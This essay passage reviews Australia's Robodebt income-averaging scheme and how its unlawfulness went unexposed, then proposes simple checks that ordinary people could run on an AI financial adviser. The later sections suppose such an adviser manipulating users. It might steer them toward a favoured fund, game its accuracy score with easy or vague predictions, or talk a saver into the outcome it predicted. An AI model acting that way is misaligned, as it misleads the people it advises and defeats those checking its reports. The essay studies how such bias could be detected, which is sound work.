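Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler system than any of these. From 2015 it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported for each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, divided by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system would spread her A$26,000 over the whole year and treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If she could not disprove this, she would receive a demand for repayment.

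According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, in November 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The scheme had not yet begun. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

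By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Social Services official intentionally misled the Ombudsman as well. In April 2017 the Ombudsman issued a nearly clean report, which concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The scheme was unlawful, but it continued after the report.

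A month earlier, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had made the first of five decisions that the scheme was unlawful. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister from the party that later replaced the government told parliament that an official inquiry had counted 424 tribunal cases against averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public, but the government didn't appeal. This meant it could keep losing cases without other recipients knowing.

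The government stopped this use of averaging only after its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, warned in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. Recipients began a class action that year. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government settled in 2020, agreeing to return more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands, and pay 400,000 people A$112 million in compensation, an average of A$280 each. The recipients reopened the case after a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, uncovered new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The first payments were due from October, nearly 12 years after the earlier legal advice, and some people will wait until at least mid-2028.

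The royal commission eventually used expert knowledge to get money for the people affected. Its recommendations, listed in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), include opening the government's algorithms to independent experts, considering a body to audit automated decisions, and publishing important tribunal rulings. Publishing the rulings would probably have helped soonest, because the tribunal had already done the expert work and recipients only needed to hear about it.

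Many recipients could also have shown that a debt was wrong without knowing any law, by using payslips to show which fortnights they had worked. But the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, and people don't always keep payslips for that long. A German voter's paper ballot is more useful as evidence because election officials have to keep it for a recount.

### Checks on AI advice that don't require understanding

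A comparable check on an AI adviser would start with a record that the saver can read when she gets the advice and that the company can't alter later. Someone could then count how many of the adviser's predictions came true, which takes no special expertise. Suppose the adviser says it is 80% sure of each of ten short-term predictions, such as whether a refund will arrive within a month, and only six come true. An adviser with well-judged confidence would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. But if users pool 100 such predictions on unrelated matters and only 62 come true, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

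Comparing an adviser's predictions with outcomes can't show whether a pension plan was good until decades later, but it can test parts of the plan sooner. If the adviser says that the favoured fund will charge about $200 in the first year on $100,000, the saver can check this against her annual statement. However, the adviser could get every charge right and still recommend that fund too often, and the comparison wouldn't expose a bias in which true statements it chose to make. A company could also improve its adviser's score by having it make only easy predictions, or claims too vague to be proved wrong.

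Predictions about people have a further weakness, because they can change what people do. Douglas makes this point about forecasts of how someone's life will turn out. If an adviser predicts that the saver will work until 68 and then talks her into it, the prediction comes true. The adviser's influence would then count as a success on a simple scorecard, even though she might have wanted to challenge it.

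To detect the adviser's bias towards a fund, savers could instead pool its recommendations. A consumer group could publish a list of the recommended funds, with a random number beside each entry. Each saver would use her number to check her own entry, and anyone could count how often each fund appeared. Readers could then see whether the favoured fund appeared far too often, without trusting an auditor's tally or knowing how the model works. As with a secret ballot, the list would not have to show who had asked or what they had said about their debts.

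This would be weaker than a recount. Savers who sent in their answers might not be typical, and a rival fund provider could submit false ones. Elections prevent this by keeping a register of voters. Someone would also have to judge whether the five funds were similar enough for each to deserve about a fifth of the recommendations, which takes some knowledge of funds but far less than understanding a language model does. For advice about whether to leave a job or look after a parent, nobody could say what share of people should get each answer.

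The saver can rely only on her own record for such questions. If she kept a note of what she wanted before she first asked the adviser, anyone she shows it to can see how much her plans have changed.
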